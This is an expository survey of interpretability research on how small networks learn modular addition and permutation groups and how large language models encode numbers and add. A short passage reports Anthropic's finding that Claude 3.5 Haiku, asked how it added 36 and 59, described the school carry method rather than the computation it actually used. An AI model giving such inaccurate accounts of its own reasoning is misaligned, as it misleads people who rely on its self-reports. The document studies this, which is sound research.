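These school formulas give the position of $a + b$. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so $a + b$ and its remainder modulo $P$ have the same position, and the network never has to divide. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b)) \cos wc + \sin(w(a+b)) \sin wc.$$

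A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns. If $P$ is prime and $k$ is not a multiple of $P$, this happens only when $a + b - c$ is a multiple of $P$, so the right answer gets the highest score.

At frequency 1, each step modulo 7 is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at $(-0.901, 0.434)$ and 5 is at $(-0.223, -0.975)$. For $3 + 5$, the first formula gives $(-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.62$, and the second gives $(0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) \approx 0.78$. The point $(0.62, 0.78)$ is the position of 1, which is correct because 8 divided by 7 leaves remainder 1. The table shows the scores at all three frequencies.

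| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but the closest wrong answers score almost as high. Modulo 113, they would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Adding several frequencies separates the right answer more clearly, because it scores 1 at every frequency while each wrong answer scores badly at one or more.

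The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores. Deleting any one of the five from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The network therefore tracks the group in the sense defined earlier. It maps each number to a position on the circles and combines positions by the same procedure for every pair, and its answers depend on the result.

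On an ordinary clock face, 6 comes right after 5, but none of the network's five frequencies puts consecutive numbers side by side. At frequency 14, for example, the neighbours of 5 are 13 and 110 (which is 8 less than 5, modulo 113), because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one step short of a full turn. Averaged over the five circles, 5 and 6 are 117 degrees apart, whereas two numbers picked at random would be about 90 degrees apart. So the network uses rotation, as a person picturing a clock might, but the numbers close together on its circles aren't the ones that person would think of as close.

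Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and this explains the late jump in accuracy. A memorised table and the clock both give the right answers on the training sums, but the clock does so with smaller parameters. The network memorised the sums in the first 1,400 passes and then gradually built the clock over the next 8,000, while its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Weight decay then removed what the network had memorised, and the accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump. What they learned evidently depended on weight decay as well as on the training examples, which bears on the sceptics' claim about what gradient descent favours.

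The circle also appears in other designs. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator, which learned to add numbers shown as pictures, combines periodic features using the same trigonometric formulas.

### Pizza and approximate remainders

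Some networks combine the two positions in another way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a variant called the pizza, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues identified in 2023. Instead of multiplying coordinates, the network takes the midpoint between the positions of $a$ and $b$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

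Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Modulo 7, the midpoint for 3 and 5 is $(-0.56, -0.27)$, and the midpoint for 4 and 4 is $(-0.90, -0.43)$, further out on the same line. These lines resemble the cuts in a pizza, and the rest of the network has to identify which one a midpoint is on. This is hard when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Another frequency can help, because the same two numbers are usually not nearly opposite on both circles.

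Zhong and colleagues found that training settings affect which variant a network learns, and that one network can contain both. The two variants may differ less than they seemed to. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) plotted the activations of clock networks and found the same filled disc that researchers had associated with the pizza variant.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both variants carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. They had expected networks to use the Chinese remainder theorem, which underlies the remainder pairs for addition modulo 6. At frequency 11, a circle for addition modulo 66 has only six positions, because $11/66$ of a turn is a sixth. Numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 share a position. Each set of numbers that share a position is a coset, the set formed by combining one fixed element with every member of a subgroup, in this case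 the multiples of 6.

There are no such subgroups modulo 67, because 67 is prime. But $11 \times 6 = 66$, so numbers that are 6 apart sit next to each other on the circle at frequency 11. A neuron that is active on one arc of the circle responds to a run such as 20, 26, 32 and 38. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different run, and together the runs identify one number.

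The six-hour clock and the remainder pairs are closely related, because both can be described by the frequencies they use. For addition modulo 6, frequency 1 gives the six hours of the clock. Frequency 2 gives three positions, one for each remainder modulo 3, and frequency 3 gives two, one for even numbers and one for odd. A network that uses frequencies 2 and 3 therefore implements the remainder system. The two systems still respond differently to probes and swaps, but those tests show which frequencies a network uses rather than which of two unrelated algorithms it runs.

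McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and found that a single wave described most first-layer neurons well. In the simpler networks, they could replace neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy. Every type of network trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned only one of these, along with others that give only approximate cosets, so the researchers gave up the exact theorem as an explanation.

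They also found that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. Each added frequency rules out a roughly constant share of the remaining wrong answers, so a few are enough. For modulus 113, their theorem implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings instead learn about $n/2$ frequencies. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding embeddings or layers reduces this number to a handful.

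### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Adding angles cannot work for $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five books, because angles give the same sum in either order, while the result of two rearrangements often depends on which comes first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that networks replace the angles with matrices. A matrix representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each element $g$ of a group so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. For five books, the simplest choice is a 5-by-5 matrix with a 1 in row $j$ and column $i$ if the book in place $i$ moves to place $j$, and 0 otherwise. On their account, a network converts the inputs to $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies these to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

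$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With the 5-by-5 matrices, this score is the number of books that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, so it reaches 5 only if $c$ is the right answer. The clock is a special case. Its matrices are 2-by-2 rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on $S_5$ in detail and found that it relied on two matrix representations that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. One, the standard representation, is a four-dimensional version of the matrices above and lowers every score by 1. The other assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. By changing coordinates, the researchers could read the four-dimensional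 matrix of $ab$ out of the hidden activations almost exactly. Removing that part of the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on cyclic and dihedral groups, but the representations a network learned varied with its random starting weights.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron received nearly the same input from all the elements in a coset of some subgroup. One type of neuron shows how this can be used to combine rearrangements. Suppose the first rearrangement moves book 1 to place $k$, and the second moves whatever is in place $m$ to place 5. Book 1 then ends up in place 5 exactly if $k = m$. The neuron assigns the values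 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v_k - v_m),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ turns negative numbers into 0. A second neuron computes the same thing with the signs reversed. If either is active, book 1 has not ended up in place 5. Neurons for all 25 combinations of book and place are enough to identify any rearrangement.

Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication in the networks except in the trivial case where the matrices are the single numbers 1 and −1. They say that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well, because counting the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share gives scores that correlate with the traces. For this type of neuron, both accounts fit because the 25 facts about which book is in which place are the 25 entries of the 5-by-5 matrix. Anyone who can read those facts from the activations can assemble the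 matrix, however the network arrived at them.

They also tested a prediction that does not follow from the matrix account. If neurons compare places, $\mathrm{ReLU}$ discards information whenever it turns a negative $v_k - v_m$ into 0. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}$ with the absolute value should then lower the loss, even though the networks were never trained with it. The average loss over 128 networks fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

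### One mechanism, two descriptions

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) identifies a structure that explains why both accounts fit. In a network trained to rearrange four books, for example, the weights contained the four corners of a tetrahedron, and the matrix of each rearrangement moved these corners onto one another. A neuron's input depends on where a corner goes, so it is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found, because all the rearrangements that send a corner to the same place form a coset. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

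$S_5$ has two four-dimensional matrix representations that cannot be broken down further, and their account also explains why networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest set of vectors that the more common representation permutes has five members, so a network needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons to use it. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore $10^2 = 100$ neurons.

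To check the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They applied the program to 100 networks trained on $S_5$, all with essentially perfect accuracy. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and took about a third as long as trying every input. It could prove nothing for roughly half, and many of those departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. A similar program based on cosets alone proved nothing for any network. That does not refute the coset account, because the choices made in turning an informal explanation into a program may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe. The effects were in the same direction as before, so the interventions are weaker evidence for the coset account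 than they had appeared.

Both descriptions of the network are compatible with the claim that it tracks the group, because on each one the states combine as the group elements do and the answers depend on the result. The earlier definition needs only one adjustment. These networks have separate embeddings for the left and right inputs, so the single map $f$ becomes three, with $f_{\text{out}}(a \star b) = f_{\text{left}}(a) \circ f_{\text{right}}(b)$. Training doesn't push the network to use one code for all three, because the network never has to take its own answer as an input.

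Claims about which concepts the network uses are less secure. Matrix representations and cosets are different mathematical ideas, yet two groups of researchers with full access to the same type of network each explained it using a different one. Wu and colleagues explain half of the networks, and give good reason to think that these use a single mechanism that fits both descriptions. Both descriptions also fit the other half, but nobody has shown how those networks get their answers.

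### Looking for commutativity, subgroups and the identity

Kvinge and colleagues started with ideas from an introductory group theory course and looked for signs of them in trained networks, rather than working out the whole algorithm. They trained transformers and simpler feed-forward networks on seven cyclic groups with between 64 and 512 elements, on $S_4$, $S_5$ and $S_6$, and on five dihedral groups with between 60 and 480 elements.

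They studied commutativity in the cyclic groups. Let $f(g_1, g_2)$ be the network's answer, right or wrong, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of test pairs that appear in both orders. Their measure, symmetric consistency, is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\,\#\{(g_1, g_2) \in \mathcal{S} : f(g_1, g_2) = f(g_2, g_1)\}.$$

A look-up table can score 1 on this measure, so they also measured, as a control, how often the network gives the same answer to two different problems with the same correct answer. Modulo 100, for example, $36 + 59$ and $59 + 36$ count towards symmetric consistency, while $36 + 59$ and $40 + 55$ count towards the control. Symmetric consistency suggests something about commutativity only if it is higher than the control.

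Both measures start high, because an untrained network gives nearly every problem the same answer. Both fall during training, but the control falls much further. Symmetric consistency then recovers faster, and both end up near 1. For part of training, networks give swapped sums the same answer more often than their accuracy would explain. Their activations are also more alike for swapped sums than for other sums with the same answer.

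Kvinge and colleagues also left one element out of training and then tested the networks on sums that contain it. Symmetric consistency on these sums fell early and did not recover, though it stayed above the 1% expected from independent guesses modulo 100. They conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

Part of this effect may come from the transformers' design, as the researchers partly acknowledge. A transformer uses the same vector for an element whether it comes first or second, apart from a marker of position. If the network makes little use of that marker, it will process a sum and its swapped version similarly, even when they contain an element absent from its training data. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could test whether transformers trained on $S_5$ also tend to give the same answer in both orders, even though that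 is often wrong in $S_5$.

Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether both inputs belong to a given subgroup. The subgroups included the rotations in two dihedral groups and the alternating subgroup of $S_5$, which consists of the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. They also trained probes on random sets of the same size for comparison. The probes generally did much better on the real subgroups, especially in later layers, although the networks' training data did not label subgroups.

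But the results varied. Some networks computed the group operation accurately even though the probes did little better than guessing. Transformers that learned $S_5$ within 20 to 50 passes through the data showed no sign of the alternating subgroup, whereas those that took more than 100 did. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that slower, grokking-like training leads to cleaner solutions. If so, equally accurate networks can differ in how much of the group's structure a researcher can find in them. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the subgroup, though Stander and colleagues found neurons that distinguish even from odd permutations in every network they trained.

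Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that networks treat the identity as special. The networks failed on the left-out elements mentioned earlier, and their accuracy on ordinary problems of the form $g \star e$ rose along with their overall accuracy, not sooner. One suggested reason is that a rule for the identity would help little, since only $2|G| - 1$ of the $|G|^2$ problems contain it, whereas commutativity applies to every problem in a cyclic group. For addition modulo 100, 199 of the 10,000 problems contain the identity.

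### Tracking a group without the concept of an identity

The clock algorithm suggests a further reason why the network doesn't treat the identity specially. The algorithm places 0 at $(1, 0)$ on every circle, and rotating any other number by zero degrees leaves it where it is. The network therefore gets $g + 0 = g$ right by the same procedure it uses for every sum, so we shouldn't expect it to learn problems with the identity earlier than others. It also doesn't need to learn commutativity separately, because $\cos wa \cos wb$ is the same in either order.

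So a network can learn a group's operation without representing the laws that mathematicians use to define a group. Its answers obey those laws because it computes them with rotations, which obey the same laws. A mathematician, by contrast, can use the concept of an identity to prove that no group has two identities, or to fill in a row and a column of the table for a group she has never seen. A network whose only task is to combine elements of one group cannot show that it has such a concept, and its training does not reward learning one.

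If understanding consists of abilities, as Avigad holds, then handling 0 correctly in every sum seems to be part of understanding the identity, but only a small part. Evidence for more advanced concepts is limited too. A neuron that responds to the cosets of one subgroup uses those particular cosets, which doesn't show that the network has a general idea of a coset that it could apply to another subgroup. Researchers correctly describe the network using cosets and matrix representations, but the network need not have these concepts itself.

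### What carries over to language models

These experiments show that a network can learn a single procedure covering a whole group from less than a third of a table of arbitrary symbols. Gradient descent can therefore produce more than patchworks or associations. Researchers should still be cautious when interpreting larger models, because they disagreed about the algorithm for $S_5$ even with every parameter, all 14,400 inputs and a complete mathematical theory of the group.

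These training conditions do not carry over to language models. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained only on the same few thousand sums, repeated up to 40,000 times, while a language model is trained on arithmetic scattered among all kinds of other text. That text also includes numbers as prices, dates and quantities, so a language model can benefit from representing their size, as these networks could not. Ordinary integers do not wrap around after 112, so a circle alone cannot represent them. And because each element had only one symbol, the experiments cannot show whether a network would use the same internal representation for a group written in two notations. Some researchers have found clock-like addition in large language models too, but the evidence for that has to come from the language models themselves.

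## Numbers and sums inside large language models

A language model's training text uses the numeral 36 for prices, ages, page numbers and bus routes as well as in sums, so what the model computes when it processes "36" has to serve many purposes. Researchers study how the model's activations encode numbers and how the model adds two encoded numbers. Most of these studies use open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are far less capable than the models that now prove theorems.

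### A circle for each digit

A model's wrong answers are a clue to how it encodes numbers. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Meta's open model Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals up to 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For instance, the answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the model represented the total as a position on a scale and read it slightly inaccurately, near misses like 834 should be the most common errors.

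They found the same pattern when they asked the model which of two numbers was larger and the numbers differed in only one digit, like 121 and 171. The model was wrong 6% of the time when the units digit differed, 3% when the tens digit differed and 8% when the hundreds digit differed. If the model represented numbers on a scale, it should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds digit differed, because those numbers are furthest apart.

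Levy and Geva then looked for the digits in the activations. They hypothesised that a model places each digit $t$ on a circle, at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right),$$

so that each step is 36 degrees and 9 is next to 0. They fitted a separate probe for the units, tens, hundreds and thousands, using 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in another open model, Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes for the digits in base 5 managed 67% and 72%, and no other base exceeded 16%. A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, worked less than 1% of the time.

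The way the models split text into tokens does not explain this result. Mistral has a token for each digit, but Llama has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999, and its token for 375 does not show that the number contains a 7. Llama must have learned the digits from how people use the numbers.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit half a turn around its circle. Half a turn adds 5 and drops any carry, so moving the tens digit changes 7 to 2, and the model should answer 325. Over all the numbers from 0 to 999, the model gave exactly the predicted answer 15% of the time when the hundreds or units digit was moved and 10% when the tens digit was. About half of the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. A similar intervention on a straight-line encoding gave the predicted number less than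 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the model's answers but don't fully determine them. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also encode each number in other ways, or may have passed some information on before layer 3, where they intervened.

Encoding each digit separately, as written numerals do, protects against small errors. An error of 1% on a scale turns 120 into 121, but an error of 1% on a digit's circle is too small to reach the next digit, so the model can correct it. Llama 3 8B gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and it can't have memorised them because there are about $10^{14}$ such sums.

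### Waves shared across models

As a point moves around a circle, its two coordinates trace a cosine wave and a sine wave. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) looked for such waves in eight models from three families (OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4), starting with the vectors that the models assign to number tokens before the first layer. All eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the models agreed perfectly, so the perfect agreement is partly a result of that choice. It is more informative that they found no such agreement for other pieces of words.

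They also designed a probe to read numbers from later layers. It turns the activations $x$ into a list of coordinates $Wx$ and gives each candidate number $n$ from 0 to 999 the score

$$\sum_j a_j \sin(f_j n + \phi_j)\,(Wx)_j.$$

Gradient descent adjusts $W$ and each wave's height $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and starting point $\phi_j$. The probe outputs the candidate with the highest score. Every number's score comes from the same waves, so the probe has little capacity to memorise individual numbers.

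Štefánik and colleagues fitted the probe to sentences about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking, and tested it on numbers they had left out. Across the layers of six models, its accuracy was usually above 90% and was lowest in the first and last layers. In Llama 1B, a probe fitted to one middle layer also worked on the others. But a probe fitted only to arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences. This is a reason for caution about the many studies of numbers that use only arithmetic prompts.

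This encoding is limited for long numbers. Models split a long numeral into several tokens, and the activations at the last token also contain information about the earlier ones. In Llama 1B, a probe could read the token just before the last one from these activations with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which begin at about a billion, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. So the model does not represent every integer, however large, in a single internal state, though it can still attend to the earlier tokens.

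Štefánik and colleagues also corrected up to 30% of a model's multiplication errors and up to 42% of its division errors by pushing the activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. They take this as evidence that the precision of the waves determines how accurate a model's arithmetic is. But the researchers supplied the right answer, so the experiment mainly shows that later layers can use the waves. It doesn't show that imprecise waves caused the errors.

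The waves and the digit circles are closely related. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers is the same as the circle for the units digit. The circle for the tens digit differs from a wave that repeats every 100 numbers, because 39 and 40 are 36 degrees apart on the circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the wave. A probe for one encoding will still partly succeed if the model uses the other, so it is hard to tell them apart with probes alone.

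Both encodings are tied to base 10, although the integers have no preferred base. Someone who grew up writing in binary would know the same integers. This shows that notation has shaped how the models represent numbers, but, as with Benacerraf's two boys, it doesn't make the encodings a mistake.

### Numbers and strings of digits

A numeral can also be just a name. The emergency number 911, for example, is not an amount, so 912 does not approximate it. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models distinguish the two uses. They asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999.

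They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of digits that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. Their numerical distance comes from research on how people perceive quantities. Apart from a tiny constant that allows for zero, it is

$$d(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|},$$

which equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It therefore treats 10 and 20 as being as far apart as 100 and 200. The two measures often disagree. By edit distance, 785 is closer to 685 (one replacement) than to 791 (two), but the numerical distances are 0.127 and 0.008.

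On average across the models, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. When the researchers used programming notation to mark the numbers as whole numbers or as strings, the ratings shifted in the expected direction, but both distances still mattered. The results in base 4 were more string-like, and for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance explained more of the variation than numerical distance.

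Marjieh and colleagues also tested the models on practical choices, such as which test tube a chemist should use if she needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has tubes with 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B chose the number with more similar digits over the one closer in value in 37% of these problems, Llama 3.1 70B in 11%, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

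Edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's similarity ratings, well above the average, yet GPT-4o almost never confused digits with amounts when the amounts mattered. The question "How similar are the two numbers?" doesn't specify in what respect, and 785 and 685 do look alike. Similarity ratings may therefore show which features of numbers a model represents, but they are weak evidence of which features it uses in a calculation.

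### The same relations in different tasks

In mathematics, the number 3 can be a count of apples, the number after 2, the result of a sum, or an example of a prime. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested whether the numbers 1 to 9 keep the same relations to one another across such uses. They recorded activations from four models, including the older BERT and GPT-2 and the newer Qwen2.5-Math, on sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples."

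Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be a model's vectors for the nine numbers in two tasks. Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled $X$ to fit $Y$ as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch:

$$M^2 = \min_{s, R, t} \lVert sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y \rVert_F^2,$$

where $s$ is the change of scale, $R$ the rotation and $t$ the shift. The average mismatch was about 0.010. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which number, it was between 0.077 and 0.273. So the nine numbers form nearly the same pattern in each task. In Qwen2.5-Math, however, the patterns lie mostly in different directions of the activation space, and the main directions for one task usually accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in another. Digits and number words likewise formed separate but roughly parallel patterns.

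These results fit a model that stores relations among numbers consistently without a single internal state for each number. They don't meet the earlier definition of notation-independence, though a later layer could still translate between the patterns fairly easily.

Hu and colleagues also measured the direction that separates odd from even numbers in Qwen2.5-Math and found it almost perpendicular to the direction for size, at 88.8 degrees. The direction that separates primes from composites was at 68.8 degrees to the size direction. They conclude that the model encodes parity as an independent feature. But among the numbers 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, while the primes are smaller on average than the composites. The angles may therefore reflect the choice of numbers as much as the model's concepts. The study includes no interventions, so it can't show whether the models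 use any of these patterns.

### How a model could add with waves or with rules

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models add by a version of the clock algorithm found in small networks. They studied GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. On their account, a model encodes a number $n$ as

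$$\left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

with several values of the period $T$, each contributing its own sine and cosine. With one period, these points form a helix, which goes round a circle while also advancing along a line. The model first builds a helix position for each number. Attention, the part of a transformer that copies information between tokens, brings both positions to the end of the prompt. Neurons in the middle layers combine them into the helix position of the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer.

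The table shows how the circles would handle 36 + 59, with the angles adding up as in the clock algorithm.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195. On the circle with period 100, 94 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees away from 95, but the circles with shorter periods separate them clearly.

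Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) gave a different account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost answers in the nineties and another might boost answers that end in 5. Only 95 gets both boosts, though neither neuron computes the sum. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

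The heuristics and the circles could describe the same mechanism, as matrices and cosets could in the networks trained on $S_5$. Kumar and colleagues, who applied the strict tests of arithmetic probes described earlier, call the heuristics a competing account, but the right-hand column of the table could be read as a list of heuristics. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 responds at one point of the circle with period 10, and a group of neurons that respond at different points can together represent any position on it.

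The accounts differ in which sums they predict each neuron will affect. If a model uses circles, the same few neurons should contribute to every sum in the range, and switching off one period should make all the answers less certain. If it uses a patchwork of rules, switching off a neuron should damage only the sums that neuron's rule covers.

### The method that Claude described

Anthropic's tracing of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is compatible with either account. Claude's parallel paths compute the sum's rough size and its last digit, which together identify the sum because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the last digit is 5 and the estimate is from 91 to 99, the only candidate within 5 of the estimate is 95. A circle with period 10 would also give the last digit, and a line or a circle with a longer period would give the rough size.

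When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and adding it to 3 and 5. The computation that Anthropic traced has no separate step for carrying the 1. It doesn't need one, because an estimate of 36 + 59 as a whole already falls in the nineties, whereas adding only the tens gives 80. Claude described a correct way to add, but not the one it had used.

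Kumar and colleagues looked for the quantities used in the school method in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied. In one test, they checked whether the shape that the activations form for a quantity remains after related quantities are removed. It remained in 253 of 1,113 cases for quantities such as the original numbers and the column sums, but in none of the 217 cases for the carries and the digits of the answer. This is only weak support for Anthropic's finding, because a column sum determines its carry, so the test will tend to attribute any shape found for the carry to the column sum. The researchers also examined only the final equals sign, and the models might use carries elsewhere.

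The mismatch between a model's method and its description of that method applies to sums the model answers immediately. If it first writes out "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those tokens become part of its input, and the carried 1 can then help determine the answer.

### Six months after August

Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points around a circle. A model could therefore answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving halfway around the circle, as a person picturing a clock might. It could instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

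Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B reaches its answer through the intermediate sum, 14. They studied questions about months, weekdays and hours, along with ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100. Using interchange interventions with linear maps, they located the step where the model combines its two inputs. When they swapped in a different starting month or number of months just before the neurons of layer 18 act, the model gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just afterward, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but swapping the result worked almost every time. Layer 18 also combined the numbers in ordinary sums.

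The researchers then moved results from one kind of question to another. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as often as it answers month questions correctly on its own. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. It gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra 100, more than 60% of the time.

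The most telling questions had the same month as the answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they are the same point on a circle of months. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the results into ordinary addition problems, the model gave different numbers. It was therefore representing a number rather than a month at that stage. A circle of months for the answer became reliably visible only from about layer 22.

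This also explains some wrong answers. The model often failed on questions like "twenty months after October". But when the researchers took its intermediate result from month questions it got wrong and copied it into an ordinary sum, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of the interventions. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month, so judging it by its answers alone would underestimate how well it adds.

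Feucht and colleagues found that the model encoded the totals in waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They fitted probes for these waves on ordinary sums, then used them to alter the model's answers about months. For example, the answer to "What is four months after March?" is July, so the sum is 7. Turning each wave to its position for 6 should make the model answer June, and such changes generally moved its answers in the predicted direction. Because the probes came from a different task, the researchers can't simply have fitted them to produce this result. But they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

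They traced most of the computation in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds at regular intervals with one of the six periods, and neurons with the same period together indicate where the sum lies on the circle for that period. Switching off just the two neurons that handle parity shifted some probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

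Each neuron in this model does look like a simple rule, but together the neurons carry out something close to the clock algorithm. The model uses the same small group of neurons for all the sums, which is evidence against a patchwork. By the earlier definition, Llama 3.1 8B comes close to tracking addition for numbers up to 100. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons, the additional errors were mostly on sums of two large numbers, so they had probably missed some neurons with long periods. They studied only one model and did not examine how it turns 14 into February.

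The model's knowledge of cycles is more limited. Feucht and colleagues found that it cannot do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, although it answers 82% to 97% of the month, weekday and hour questions correctly when the step is no longer than one full cycle. Most of its errors were on questions whose answer passes the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. A mathematician would see "six months after August" and "8 + 6 modulo 12" as the same problem. Llama uses the same procedure to add months and numbers, but apparently does not use its procedure for wrapping around on both.

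### Shapes that a model may not use

The circle of months is clearly visible in Llama's activations when it reads the question, but the model does not use it to do the addition. Hindupur and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which seems to compare two numbers using a straight direction rather than the visible curve.

They also worked out how the comparison proceeds. The model encodes the size of each number along a direction of its own. Attention then copies the first number to the position of the second, where the activations contain the sum

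$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

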